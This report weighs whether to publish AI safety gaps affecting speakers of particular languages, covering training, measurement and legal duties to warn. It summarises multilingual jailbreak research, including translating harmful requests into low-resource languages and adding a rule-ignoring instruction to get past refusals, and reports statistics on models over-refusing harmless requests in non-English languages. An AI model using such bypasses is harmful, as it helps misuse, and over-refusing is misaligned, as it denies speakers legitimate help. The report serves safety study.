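# Whether to publish AI safety gaps that affect speakers of particular languages

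## What a language safety gap is and what disclosing it involves

A language safety gap is the difference between how often an AI model responds unsafely in one language and how often it does so in a reference language, usually English, when given comparable requests. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with crime or violence and to respond carefully to people in distress. That training tends to work better in some languages than in others, as researchers have documented since 2023. Whoever finds such a gap has to decide whether to publish it. Speakers of the language may want to know that the model protects them less well, but people looking for a way around its refusals may want the same information.

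### How a model learns to refuse, and in which languages

A model picks up dozens of languages in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text that contains them. It learns very little about refusing harmful requests until later in training. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested malicious requests on the bare pre-trained version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Among the answers that addressed the request, 77.4% were harmful in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models, though some have many millions of speakers.

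Developers add the caution afterwards by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with good refusals, which it learns to imitate. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

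A developer can add filters around a finished model. These are separate classifiers that check inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how much difference these filters make. The two products are the same trained model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted users. Anthropic accepts that Fable's filters will also block some harmless work.

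Filters also have language problems. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that the makers of two recent filter models report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but that much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated English. They also tested how well five open moderation systems could tell harmful messages from harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. Because a filter can narrow a gap in the underlying model or open a new one, a reported gap means little unless the reader knows whether the testers had the filters on.

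A model's caution does not simply extend to every language it can use, partly because most of the safety examples are in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists the obstacles to collecting examples in other languages. Native speakers willing to do such unpleasant work are slow and costly to recruit, machine translation leaves out local context, and language models that could generate the data tend to refuse because it is harmful by design.

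But more translated examples may not be enough. Shen and colleagues translated the same safety data into several high- and low-resource languages and fine-tuned Llama 2 on it. The rate of harmful responses fell to 57.4% in the high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in the low-resource ones, widening the gap from 3 percentage points to 13. Their reward model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. They attribute the problem to pre-training, arguing that a model with little ability in a language cannot learn much from safety training in it. This is plausible, but their direct test of it is weak. When they started from a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training, the harmful rate dropped by 2.4 points in both groups, leaving the gap unchanged.

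Some of a model's caution carries over from one language to another. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, cite evidence that models' internal representation of refusal is partly shared across languages. The transfer is therefore uneven, and recent test results vary widely. Neuwinger and colleagues found average gaps of about fourteen points, while in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of the 61 model configurations did worse in English.

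### Who gets hurt

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws the most useful early distinction, between unintentional and intentional bypassing of safeguards. The researchers had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine other languages, then tested the requests on the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two scenarios. The "unintentional" scenario represents people who write in their own language and bypass the safeguards without meaning to, so the researchers sent the translated requests unchanged. The "intentional" scenario represents people who want to defeat the safeguards, so the researchers added an English instruction, taken from a public website, that tells the model to ignore its rules.

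| Unsafe responses | English | Average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, unintentional | 0.63% | 10.19% |
| GPT-4, unintentional | 0.95% | 5.96% |
| ChatGPT, intentional | 72.06% | 80.92% |
| GPT-4, intentional | 28.25% | 40.71% |

In the unintentional scenario, the rate was higher in languages with less available text. For GPT-4, it was 3.60% in high-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource ones. In Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, it was 12.7%. Subtracting the English rate gives a language safety gap of 9.2 points for the low-resource group and 11.8 for Bengali. These models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest.

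The label "unintentional" needs some care because Deng and colleagues drew 300 of their requests from a collection that people had written to make a model misbehave. Their figures therefore show how the models handled hostile requests in each language, not how often an ordinary speaker would meet harmful content. Who is harmed matters most for publication, and intention doesn't settle that, so this report sorts gaps by their victims. A protection gap harms speakers of the language, while a misuse gap lets someone obtain harmful help that the model would refuse in another language.

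Deng and colleagues give an example of a protection gap. When they asked ChatGPT a question about hiding self-harm, it answered safely in English and Chinese but unsafely in Thai and Swahili. The person at risk is the user, who is writing in their own language. Chatbots have since improved on this subject. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal or psychotic states and found newer models far less likely to encourage suicide outright, though most would still help with tasks such as a farewell note. An overall improvement can still leave some languages behind. A protection gap may also be subtler than a dangerous answer. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English and Chinese in two models, warns that screening may treat the two communities differently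 if a model's judgements of depression shift with the language.

The standard example of a misuse gap is a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach. Sabadin and colleagues recount that translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that the higher figure is for several languages tried together, and that the attack required only ordinary translation software. Neither the person asking nor the victim needs to speak the language, since an answer that helps with a violent crime could lead to someone being hurt anywhere.

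The two kinds of gap also need different measures. For a speaker in distress who is limited to one language, the relevant measure is the unsafe rate in that language. A determined attacker can try one language after another, so the risk depends on whether any of them works. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4's average unsafe rate in the unintentional scenario was 5.96%, but 27.30% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one language.

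Some cases fall under both headings. For example, someone might exploit a model's thin safety training in a language to produce a fraudulent message, or propaganda against an ethnic minority, and send it to people who read that language. This exploits a misuse gap and harms the language's speakers. A filter that handles the language badly may also fail to protect them from the message. Sabadin and colleagues describe two precedents from social media. An assessment commissioned by Facebook found that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, and Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both concern moderation of what people posted, so they are evidence about the missing protection, not about AI-written hate. Lemofouet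 and colleagues cite a 2025 study closer to the present subject, in which an open model produced content in Hausa, a major West African language, that could amplify hate speech.

### Three things that resemble a safety gap

Models are also just worse at many languages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A wrong answer about a holiday is a quality problem and harms nobody much. The trouble for anyone measuring safety is that incompetence can hide danger. Shen and colleagues deal with this by sorting responses into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and computing two rates:

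- Harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)
- Following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all responses)

In one low-resource language they tested, GPT-4 addressed the request in 65% of its responses (the following rate), and 28% of those were harmful (the harmful rate). Deng and colleagues, who divide by all responses, would have reported about 18% as harmful. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will misjudge the other. A model that gets better at following requests in the language may also become more dangerous before it becomes safer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) warns for similar reasons that a test can end up measuring capability instead of safety.

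A quality failure is sometimes also a safety failure. The Hausa study also found that the model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The cause may have been a simple lack of knowledge, but the advice was unsafe, so it counts towards the gap.

Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, is the opposite error. Neuwinger and colleagues measured it using pairs of requests with the same wording except for the harmful part. One open model gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests in their main test but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The second figure is probably too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. A developer could eliminate a language safety gap by making its model refuse nearly everything in that language, but people who speak the language would be worse off. Lucas and colleagues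 describe the kind of question that gets wrongly refused, such as one about religious practice that a system mistakes for extremism.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint test in ten languages by government AI institutes and offices, in which such disagreements came up repeatedly. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that one request meant to elicit copyright infringement was legal, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada. Annotators also found that in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi the models avoided blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. A tester who expects an English-style "no" could easily misread those answers. Some apparent gaps come from applying one country's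 rules to another country's language, and publishing them as safety failures would mislead readers.

### What "disclosure" covers

If the gap is real, whoever knows about it has five choices to make, and most arguments about disclosure are about one or two of them.

One choice is who discloses the gap. Developers can do it in a system card. Anthropic's includes the sentence "Output quality varies by language", which concerns quality and names no language. Outside researchers can also do it. Several of Deng's co-authors, who tested OpenAI's models, worked at Alibaba, itself an AI developer. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes twelve linguists who checked how three chatbots answered refugees' questions in Arabic, Pashto, Farsi and Kurdish. States can do it too, as the institutes behind the ten-language test did.

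The discloser also chooses whether to make a gap public or tell only the developer, a regulator or a group of vetted researchers. Timing depends partly on this choice. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Otherwise, disclosure can come when the model is released or as soon as somebody finds the problem. If Shen and colleagues are right about pre-training, some fixes will have to wait for a new model.

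The language of the disclosure deserves more attention than it gets. A warning in an English research paper will reach other researchers, and probably a capable attacker, well before it reaches a Hausa speaker with a question about a household product. Lemofouet and colleagues searched only English-language studies for their review and acknowledge that they may have missed locally published work. Translation is possible. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, which tests filters on identical refugee scenarios in English and Farsi, provides its safety policy in both languages.

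The remaining choice is the level of detail. From least to most, a disclosure can reveal:

1. that a gap exists, with no language named;
2. which language it affects;
3. how large it is;
4. what type of harm it involves, for instance poor replies about self-harm or help with violent crime;
5. the test items, meaning the requests themselves and perhaps the model's answers.

In practice, disclosers skip levels of detail. Neuwinger and colleagues' headline figures give the size of a gap but not the language, because they average over as many as 60 languages. Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* discloses at the most detailed level, with 655 annotated items from the refugee study, but these are questions that people seeking asylum might really ask, and a reader learns little from them about causing harm. Deng and colleagues also released their test set, which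 consists of harmful requests. The same level of disclosure can therefore carry very different risks for a protection gap and a misuse gap.

Whether to name the model is a separate decision that applies to every item on the list. Vij and colleagues name the languages, give rates and types of harm, and release their test data, but call the two systems "Model A" and "Model B". They say which two models they tested without matching them to the labels, so readers can't tell which did worse. The results therefore warn speakers in general terms but don't help anyone choose between the products.

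Disclosing a language safety gap involves deciding, for a particular gap in a particular model, who should tell whom, when, in how much detail and in what language. People who favour disclosure can disagree on all of these. One may want a prompt public warning in the affected language with no test items, while another may want a full dataset released in English after the developer has had ninety days' notice.

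## How reliably a gap can be measured

Research from 2023 described a simple pattern in which models behave less safely the less digital text a language has. Deng and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 fit this pattern, and Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models write more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues still described the pattern as consistent across the literature.

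A general warning about low-resource languages can't replace measuring each gap, because some models show no clear link between a language's resources and how safely they respond in it. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) describes an early test that put 100 harmful requests to five models in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. Two of the models complied more often in lower-resource languages. For the other three, the link between language resources and compliance was not statistically significant.

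### Models that do worse in English

Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo of Stanford University reported a much larger test in May 2026, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of requests in ten languages, and put every request ten times to each of 61 model configurations, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT models often did have their highest unsafe rate in a low-resource language. But 22 configurations had their highest rate in English, including all 16 from the Grok family. Grok's English rate was 6 to 9 percentage points above its rate in any low-resource language.

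The count of 22 needs some care because the 61 configurations come from only 16 underlying models, which the researchers ran at up to four levels of randomness. Twenty of the 22 belong to two families, Grok and DeepSeek. When the researchers repeated the test on another set of requests, XSafety, they again found 22 configurations (this time out of 53) that did worst in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The reversal is probably real, but which models show it depends partly on the test set.

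Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, show how much the style of the requests matters. The researchers, from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, compared 14 models in English and Korean. They began with elaborate prompts that experts had designed to trick a model into helping, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how much serious harmful content they contained. The scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean. The researchers then cut the same requests down to one or two plain sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points, but this hid a split:

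| Difference between English and Korean | Elaborate prompts (harm score) | Plain requests (compliance rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.0 points lower in Korean | 4.5 points lower in Korean |
| Five open models | 13.7 points lower in Korean | 6.0 points higher in Korean |

As a group, the open models (whose trained weights anyone can download) looked safer in Korean than in English on the test that used elaborate prompts and less safe on the other, though both tests had the same harmful aims. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tricks in the elaborate prompts became less effective when translated because experts had refined them against American models. A tester who used only those prompts would have told Korean speakers that the open models were safer for them than for English speakers.

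So for the leading closed models, at least in Korean, the old gap had disappeared or even reversed. But *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages and found that, on average, each model responded unsafely in those languages to between 21.9% and 44.4% of the requests it had handled safely in English. However, nine of the ten models changed rank when the same responses were scored in three different ways. The models may also be fairly old, because Welo Data (2025) announced what appears to be the same study in November 2025. A copy of the release gives the same numbers of models and languages.

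Counting only requests that drew a safe answer in English can also show a gap where the overall rates are equal, because the answers to those requests can get worse in another language but can't get better. The Canadian team saw something close to this in Cantonese during the ten-language joint test that Singapore's AI safety institute led. Vij and colleagues report that acceptable English answers paired with unacceptable Cantonese ones were about as common as the reverse, so the difference between the two unsafe rates would be roughly zero.

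### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A raw unsafe rate combines several causes. The model may be careless in every language, some requests may be hard for any model to recognise as harmful, and the language may make everything harder. Zhang and colleagues separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In their version the model takes the place of the student, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is:

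P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean:

- θ: the model's general robustness, the same in every language
- δ: how much more or less robust that model is in this language
- β: the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ: the language's difficulty, which applies to every model and prompt
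- τ: the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. An invented model with θ = 2, given a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1, therefore responds safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has τ = 1.5 in that language, it falls further to σ(0), or 50%. The drop from γ would affect nearly everything a speaker asks, while the drop from τ affects only this prompt, and a developer might be able to fix it with a few training examples.

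The formula alone doesn't determine how much of a failure is due to γ and how much to τ. Adding 1 to a language's difficulty (γ) and subtracting 1 from every prompt-specific gap (τ) in that language gives exactly the same predictions. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most of the remaining values of τ were small. These choices are reasonable, but the estimates depend on them. The estimates also depend on the choice of English as the reference language. When the researchers refitted the model with each of the other languages as the reference, two lists of the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but a good part of each list still changes with the reference.

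Once the causes are separated, part of the 2023 pattern reappears. In the two languages with the fewest resources, 34% and 44% of the prompts were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. The same model also more often gave a safe answer on one try and an unsafe one on the next in low-resource languages. A test that runs each prompt only once will therefore be noisiest in the languages where people most want to know whether a gap exists.

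The method predicts fairly well. When the researchers hid all the results for one language, the fitted model still distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones with a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they hid all of one developer's models, the score was 0.834, slightly below the 0.863 from a simple table of how often other models had responded safely to each prompt in each language. For someone deciding whether to warn about a new model, the more elaborate statistics may add little to the record of which prompts have led to unsafe responses before.

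### Translations that change the question

Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions and argue that most of these tools still assume a setting where English dominates. Many tests are English requests translated into other languages, and bad translations can make a gap appear where there is none.

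Zhang and colleagues asked speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to recheck 945 translations from MultiJail, which should be one of the better sets because native speakers translated it. The reviewers rated 40 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the sample. One request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming a car. A model can safely answer the second request, but a judge who has the English original in mind may mark the answer as unsafe.

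How much translation errors distort the results depends on what the tester reports. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps, so it has little effect on an average over hundreds of prompts. But six of the 50 most extreme gaps involved severe mistranslations, about three times as many as expected by chance. Someone who illustrates a gap with its most shocking example therefore risks picking a translation error. Translation errors can also distort small differences between languages. In the European test, one model accepted 19 of 100 harmful requests in Latvian, but two of the 19 had become harmless in translation. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* concludes that such errors could invalidate borderline results.

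A correctly translated prompt can still be an odd thing for a speaker to ask. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps, and they found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Prompts can be rewritten to fit local conditions, but researchers disagree about how this affects the results. Neuwinger and colleagues found that localised prompts exposed failures that translated ones had missed. Lee and colleagues found that replacing American places and institutions with Korean ones made answers about 4 points less harmful on average, but they cite another Korean study, *CAGE*, that found the opposite. They attribute the difference to the kinds of harm tested and how each team wrote its prompts. A translated test may therefore overstate or understate the risk to people who ask about their own surroundings.

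Some requests are doubtful tests of safety in any language. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate how hostile MultiJail's 315 requests are, and it classed 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing this request is scored as safe, though an answer would help the person asking.

### Refusals that are really incomprehension

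A model can also have a low unsafe rate because its comprehension is poor. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101's unsafe rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. The study also attributes the lower Yoruba rates of two other models to poor comprehension. Among models with higher unsafe rates in Yoruba, the largest gap was 23 points, from 18% in English to 41%.

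An average over the six models would have mixed these cases together, and the models that understood least would have lowered the gap. The study addresses this by reporting comprehension next to the unsafe rate and treating a negative gap as good news only when comprehension is high.

Incomprehension doesn't explain every reversal. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok family, the only one that showed signs of it, and classed 2.2% of the responses as failures to understand. Correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from models that did worst in English, and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

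A model that refuses harmful requests may still serve speakers poorly if it refuses harmless ones just as readily. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports on one open model tested in English and eleven other languages. The model refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, so its language safety gap was small, but it also refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Lee and colleagues likewise found that some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean. A single combined score would hide this difference. Calling such a model "equally safe" in every language would be accurate but would leave out the extra refusals of harmless requests, which its users are most likely to notice.

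### Versions and settings

A measured gap applies to the model version tested, and newer versions are not always safer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku gave unsafe responses 2.3% of the time across the ten languages, and the later Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 4.4% of the time at the same setting. Results also depend on the settings. Within most model families, configurations with more randomness had higher unsafe rates, and rates across the Grok family ranged from 5.3% to 28.1%. Someone who repeats a published test at other settings may get a different result without either being wrong.

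Comparisons over time are also weak. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that a small open model gave unsafe responses to 9.3% of requests in five languages other than English, and compares this with the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach reported for GPT-4. It describes the lower figure as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be so, but the two tests used different models and counted successes differently, so the comparison can't show how fast gaps are closing, let alone whether publicity had any effect.

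### Chance and the judge

Suppose a tester puts 300 harmful requests to a model in English and the same 300 in a language X. The model gives 9 unsafe answers in English (3%) and 24 in X (8%), so the measured gap is 5 percentage points. A different 300 requests would have given somewhat different numbers. The usual estimate of the standard error is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 300 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 0.0185

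The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but the data fit a trivial difference almost as well as a serious one. The formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, and comparing each request with its own translation would often narrow the interval a little. With 100 requests per language and the same rates, the interval would run from −1.3 to 11.3 points, which includes zero. Measuring this gap to within one point would take nearly 4,000 requests per language.

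Published tests are often smaller than the one in this example. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a test in which the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and between five and eight in each of five other languages. The five languages pooled differ clearly from English, but the difference for the language with five unsafe answers falls just short of the conventional threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06 on Fisher's exact test). The test therefore supports a claim about the group better than a claim about that language, even though speakers of that language would read the warning.

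Testing many languages also produces false positives. If a tester compares 60 languages with English and there are no real gaps, about three will cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Someone who publishes only the worst results will tend to exaggerate the gaps. The European test corrected for multiple comparisons, which is one reason it found the link with resources in only two models.

Testers with thousands of answers to grade usually rely on an automated judge, a language model that labels each answer as safe or unsafe, and testing more requests doesn't correct the judge's errors. Suppose that in the invented example the judge makes no mistakes in English and catches every unsafe answer in X, but wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers in X. If the true unsafe rate in X is p, the measured rate will be p + 0.05 × (1 − p). Setting this equal to the measured 0.08 gives p = 0.03 / 0.95, or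 about 3.2%. Roughly 15 of the 24 answers labeled unsafe were therefore safe, and the gap nearly disappears.

The opposite mistake would hide harm. In the table, the reported figures stay at 3% in English and 8% in X, and only the judge's errors in X change.

| Judge's errors in X | True unsafe rate in X | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5 points |
| Wrongly flags 5% of safe answers | 3.2% | 0.2 points |
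| Misses a third of unsafe answers | 12% | 9 points |

Vij and colleagues had people at the participating institutes review the automated judge's verdicts in their own languages. The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin Chinese at 10.6%. Japanese and Mandarin are high-resource languages, so testers can't assume that a judge is reliable in a language just because plenty of text exists in it. Safety scores in every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English, so the disagreement in Japanese was larger than any of those gaps.

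The most common cause was that the judge missed harm. When a model opened with a warning but gave the harmful information anyway, the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The Canadian team added that the judge accepted answers that encouraged bad behaviour without giving detailed steps, and that it ignored regional context. These mistakes resemble the last row of the table more than the middle one, so an automated test in these languages might well understate a gap. An overall disagreement rate isn't enough to correct the result, which requires both the share of safe answers wrongly flagged and the share of unsafe answers missed in each language.

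Vij and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by letting the human verdict override the judge's. Human verdicts have weaknesses too, since most languages had few reviewers and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The institutes attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth may come from the reviewers.

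Larger studies can't check every response by hand, so they rely on automated judges. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with human evaluators on 93.2% to 96.6% of 300 sampled responses, but disagreement on the other 3% to 7% is about as large as a five-point gap. The sample contained only 30 responses per language. Native speakers checked three of the languages, and the evaluators read the rest through Google Translate. If a judge wrongly labelled 5% of answers in some language, a sample of 30 would show no errors about one time in five. Agreement was also higher in English (0.96, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement) than across all ten languages (0.80 to 0.83), as one would expect if the judge were better at English.

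Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in Korean. They tested 24 judge configurations in voting panels of three. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the panel that best matched human experts in English scored 0.88 in English and 0.75 on Korean prompts adapted to local conditions. They chose another panel that matched the experts better across both languages. When people graded a sample, all five models checked showed less harm in Korean, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the gap than for its exact size.

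### What a checkable claim states

"Model M is less safe for speakers of X" could mean any of the things above. For a developer or an independent tester to check it, the claim has to specify:

- **the model**: its exact version, the dates of the test, the settings, and whether the filters were on;
- **the language**: the dialect and script, and the country whose laws and customs decided what counted as harmful;
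- **the requests**: how many there were, what types of harm they covered, whether they were plain or designed to trick the model, and who translated or wrote them;
- **the results**: the unsafe rate in both languages with an interval for the difference, the number of tries per request, and separate rates for incomprehension and over-refusal;
- **the judge**: who or what graded the answers, and how often it made each kind of error in each language when native speakers checked it.

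The requests don't have to be public, since a developer or a trusted laboratory can rerun them privately. Whoever writes a notice for ordinary speakers needs all the other details first, however many of them the notice includes, because "8% against 3%" could describe a model that gives X speakers four times as many unsafe answers as English speakers, or one that treats the two groups almost the same.

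## What speakers are owed: the right to know and its limits

Suppose a tester has shown, with all the details that a checkable claim needs, that a chatbot gives dangerous replies to people in distress more often in language X than in English. The case for telling X speakers has five premises:

1. X speakers who use the chatbot bear a risk.
2. They can't detect it themselves.
3. Someone else knows about it.
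4. Knowing would let them choose differently.
5. Anyone who knows of such a risk should tell the people who bear it.

The second premise is the hardest to dispute. A user sees only her own conversations, and even a bilingual user would have to send hundreds of requests in each language to tell an 8% rate of unsafe replies from a 3% rate. The third premise holds only for a developer that has tested X. A developer could then avoid the duty by not testing, so the premise should also cover what a careful developer would have found.

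Because of its first premise, the argument applies mostly to protection gaps. The victims of a misuse gap may speak any language, so X speakers have no more claim to know about it than anyone else, unless the gap exposes them in particular to fraud or propaganda.

The fifth premise needs the most support. People know many things that would be useful to strangers, and nobody thinks they have to announce them all. Respect for people's own decisions, honesty in trade and equal treatment could each give someone who knows about a gap a duty to disclose it, but these duties would fall on different people and protect different users.

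### Deciding which risks to take

Medical law has the most developed account of why someone who knows of a risk must tell the person who bears it. Many American courts used to require doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). It reasoned that the duty exists so that patients can decide on their own treatment, so its extent depends on what they need to know. A doctor must therefore disclose any "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

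The judges also doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of not disclosing. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't settle what it owes X speakers by pointing out that its competitors don't mention X either.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about a diabetic woman whose obstetrician hadn't told her about a risk of vaginal birth. It added that a doctor must disclose a risk that the doctor knows, or should know, this particular patient would care about. The court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because the nature of the harm, its effect on the patient's life and the available alternatives all matter. It discussed an earlier case about a roughly 1% risk of fetal brain damage from chickenpox, where the judge observed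 that a doctor might consider the risk insubstantial while the patient noticed that it doubled the background risk. Similarly, a chatbot's 1% rate of dangerous replies about self-harm could matter more to speakers than a 10% rate of mildly offensive replies.

Neither court asked doctors to mention everything. *Canterbury* excluded remote risks that would make no difference to the decision, dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, and dangers that the patient has already discovered. X speakers can notice a chatbot's clumsy grammar without learning that its advice about medicines is less safe, so a developer might argue that they already know chatbots are bad at X, but that wouldn't show that they know about this danger.

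These cases don't bind AI developers, and LSU Law's *Reasonable-Person Standard* notes that some US states still judge doctors by professional custom. A doctor also knows the patient she recommends a treatment to and needs consent before touching them, while a developer never meets its millions of users. But the reason for the duty carries over. *Montgomery* describes the duty as the counterpart of the patient's entitlement to decide which risks to run. People have that entitlement whether or not they pay, so the same reasoning covers free users and people whose clinic uses the chatbot.

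It is less clear that an outside researcher shares the developer's duty to tell speakers about the gap, because she hasn't recommended the chatbot to anyone. She is more like a passer-by who notices that a bridge is unsafe. She has a good reason to speak up, but a serious harm from speaking could outweigh that reason more easily than it could outweigh the developer's duty.

### Honest selling and the duty to warn

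Consumer law starts from what the seller has led people to believe. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), the US consumer-protection agency, said it treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choice. This test favours X speakers because the agency takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of any group a company targets, and presumes that information about health or safety would affect consumers' choices. A developer that advertised in X couldn't defend itself by showing that English speakers understood the product's limits, and a line in an English system card wouldn't necessarily correct a misleading advertisement.

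But the agency adds that an omission is deceptive only if it makes a claim or reasonable expectation misleading, not merely because the missing information would have helped consumers. A developer that advertises its chatbot as safe in a hundred languages clearly creates an expectation of safety in each of them. The case is harder if the developer only lists X among its supported languages. The FTC holds that selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so X speakers could argue that support for X implies reasonable safety in X.

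European Union law has a similar rule. Article 7 of the 2005 directive on *Unfair Commercial Practices* prohibits traders from omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed "transactional decision", if the omission is likely to change the decision. It treats unclear or unintelligible information the same way, which could describe an English notice for people who read only X. The annex also covers traders who deal with customers in a language that isn't official in the trader's own country. They may not promise these customers after-sales service and then provide it only in another language, unless they clearly said so before the sale. That rule concerns customer service, not safety, but X speakers would have much the same complaint about a chatbot that its developer promoted in X but made safe mainly in English.

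Manufacturers also have a duty to warn of dangers in their products, and in *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993) the California Supreme Court considered whether the warning must be in a language the buyer can read. In March 1986, a mother who read only Spanish gave children's aspirin to her baby, who was less than four months old and seemed to have a cold. The package warned in English about Reye's syndrome, a rare illness associated with aspirin use in children with viral infections. The baby developed the syndrome and suffered severe brain damage. His lawyers presented evidence that the manufacturer knew Hispanic families were an important part of its market and had advertised the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York. The court nevertheless held that the company had no duty to print the warning in Spanish, because state and federal law required it only in English.

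Some of the court's reasons were practical. The parties agreed that people in the United States speak over 148 languages, and the judges feared that inserts in many languages would be costly and too bulky for users to find their own language. Most of these concerns don't apply to a chatbot, which can detect the language a user is writing in and show one notice in that language. Someone still has to translate the notice accurately, but that is a reasonable burden for a company that sells a product in X.

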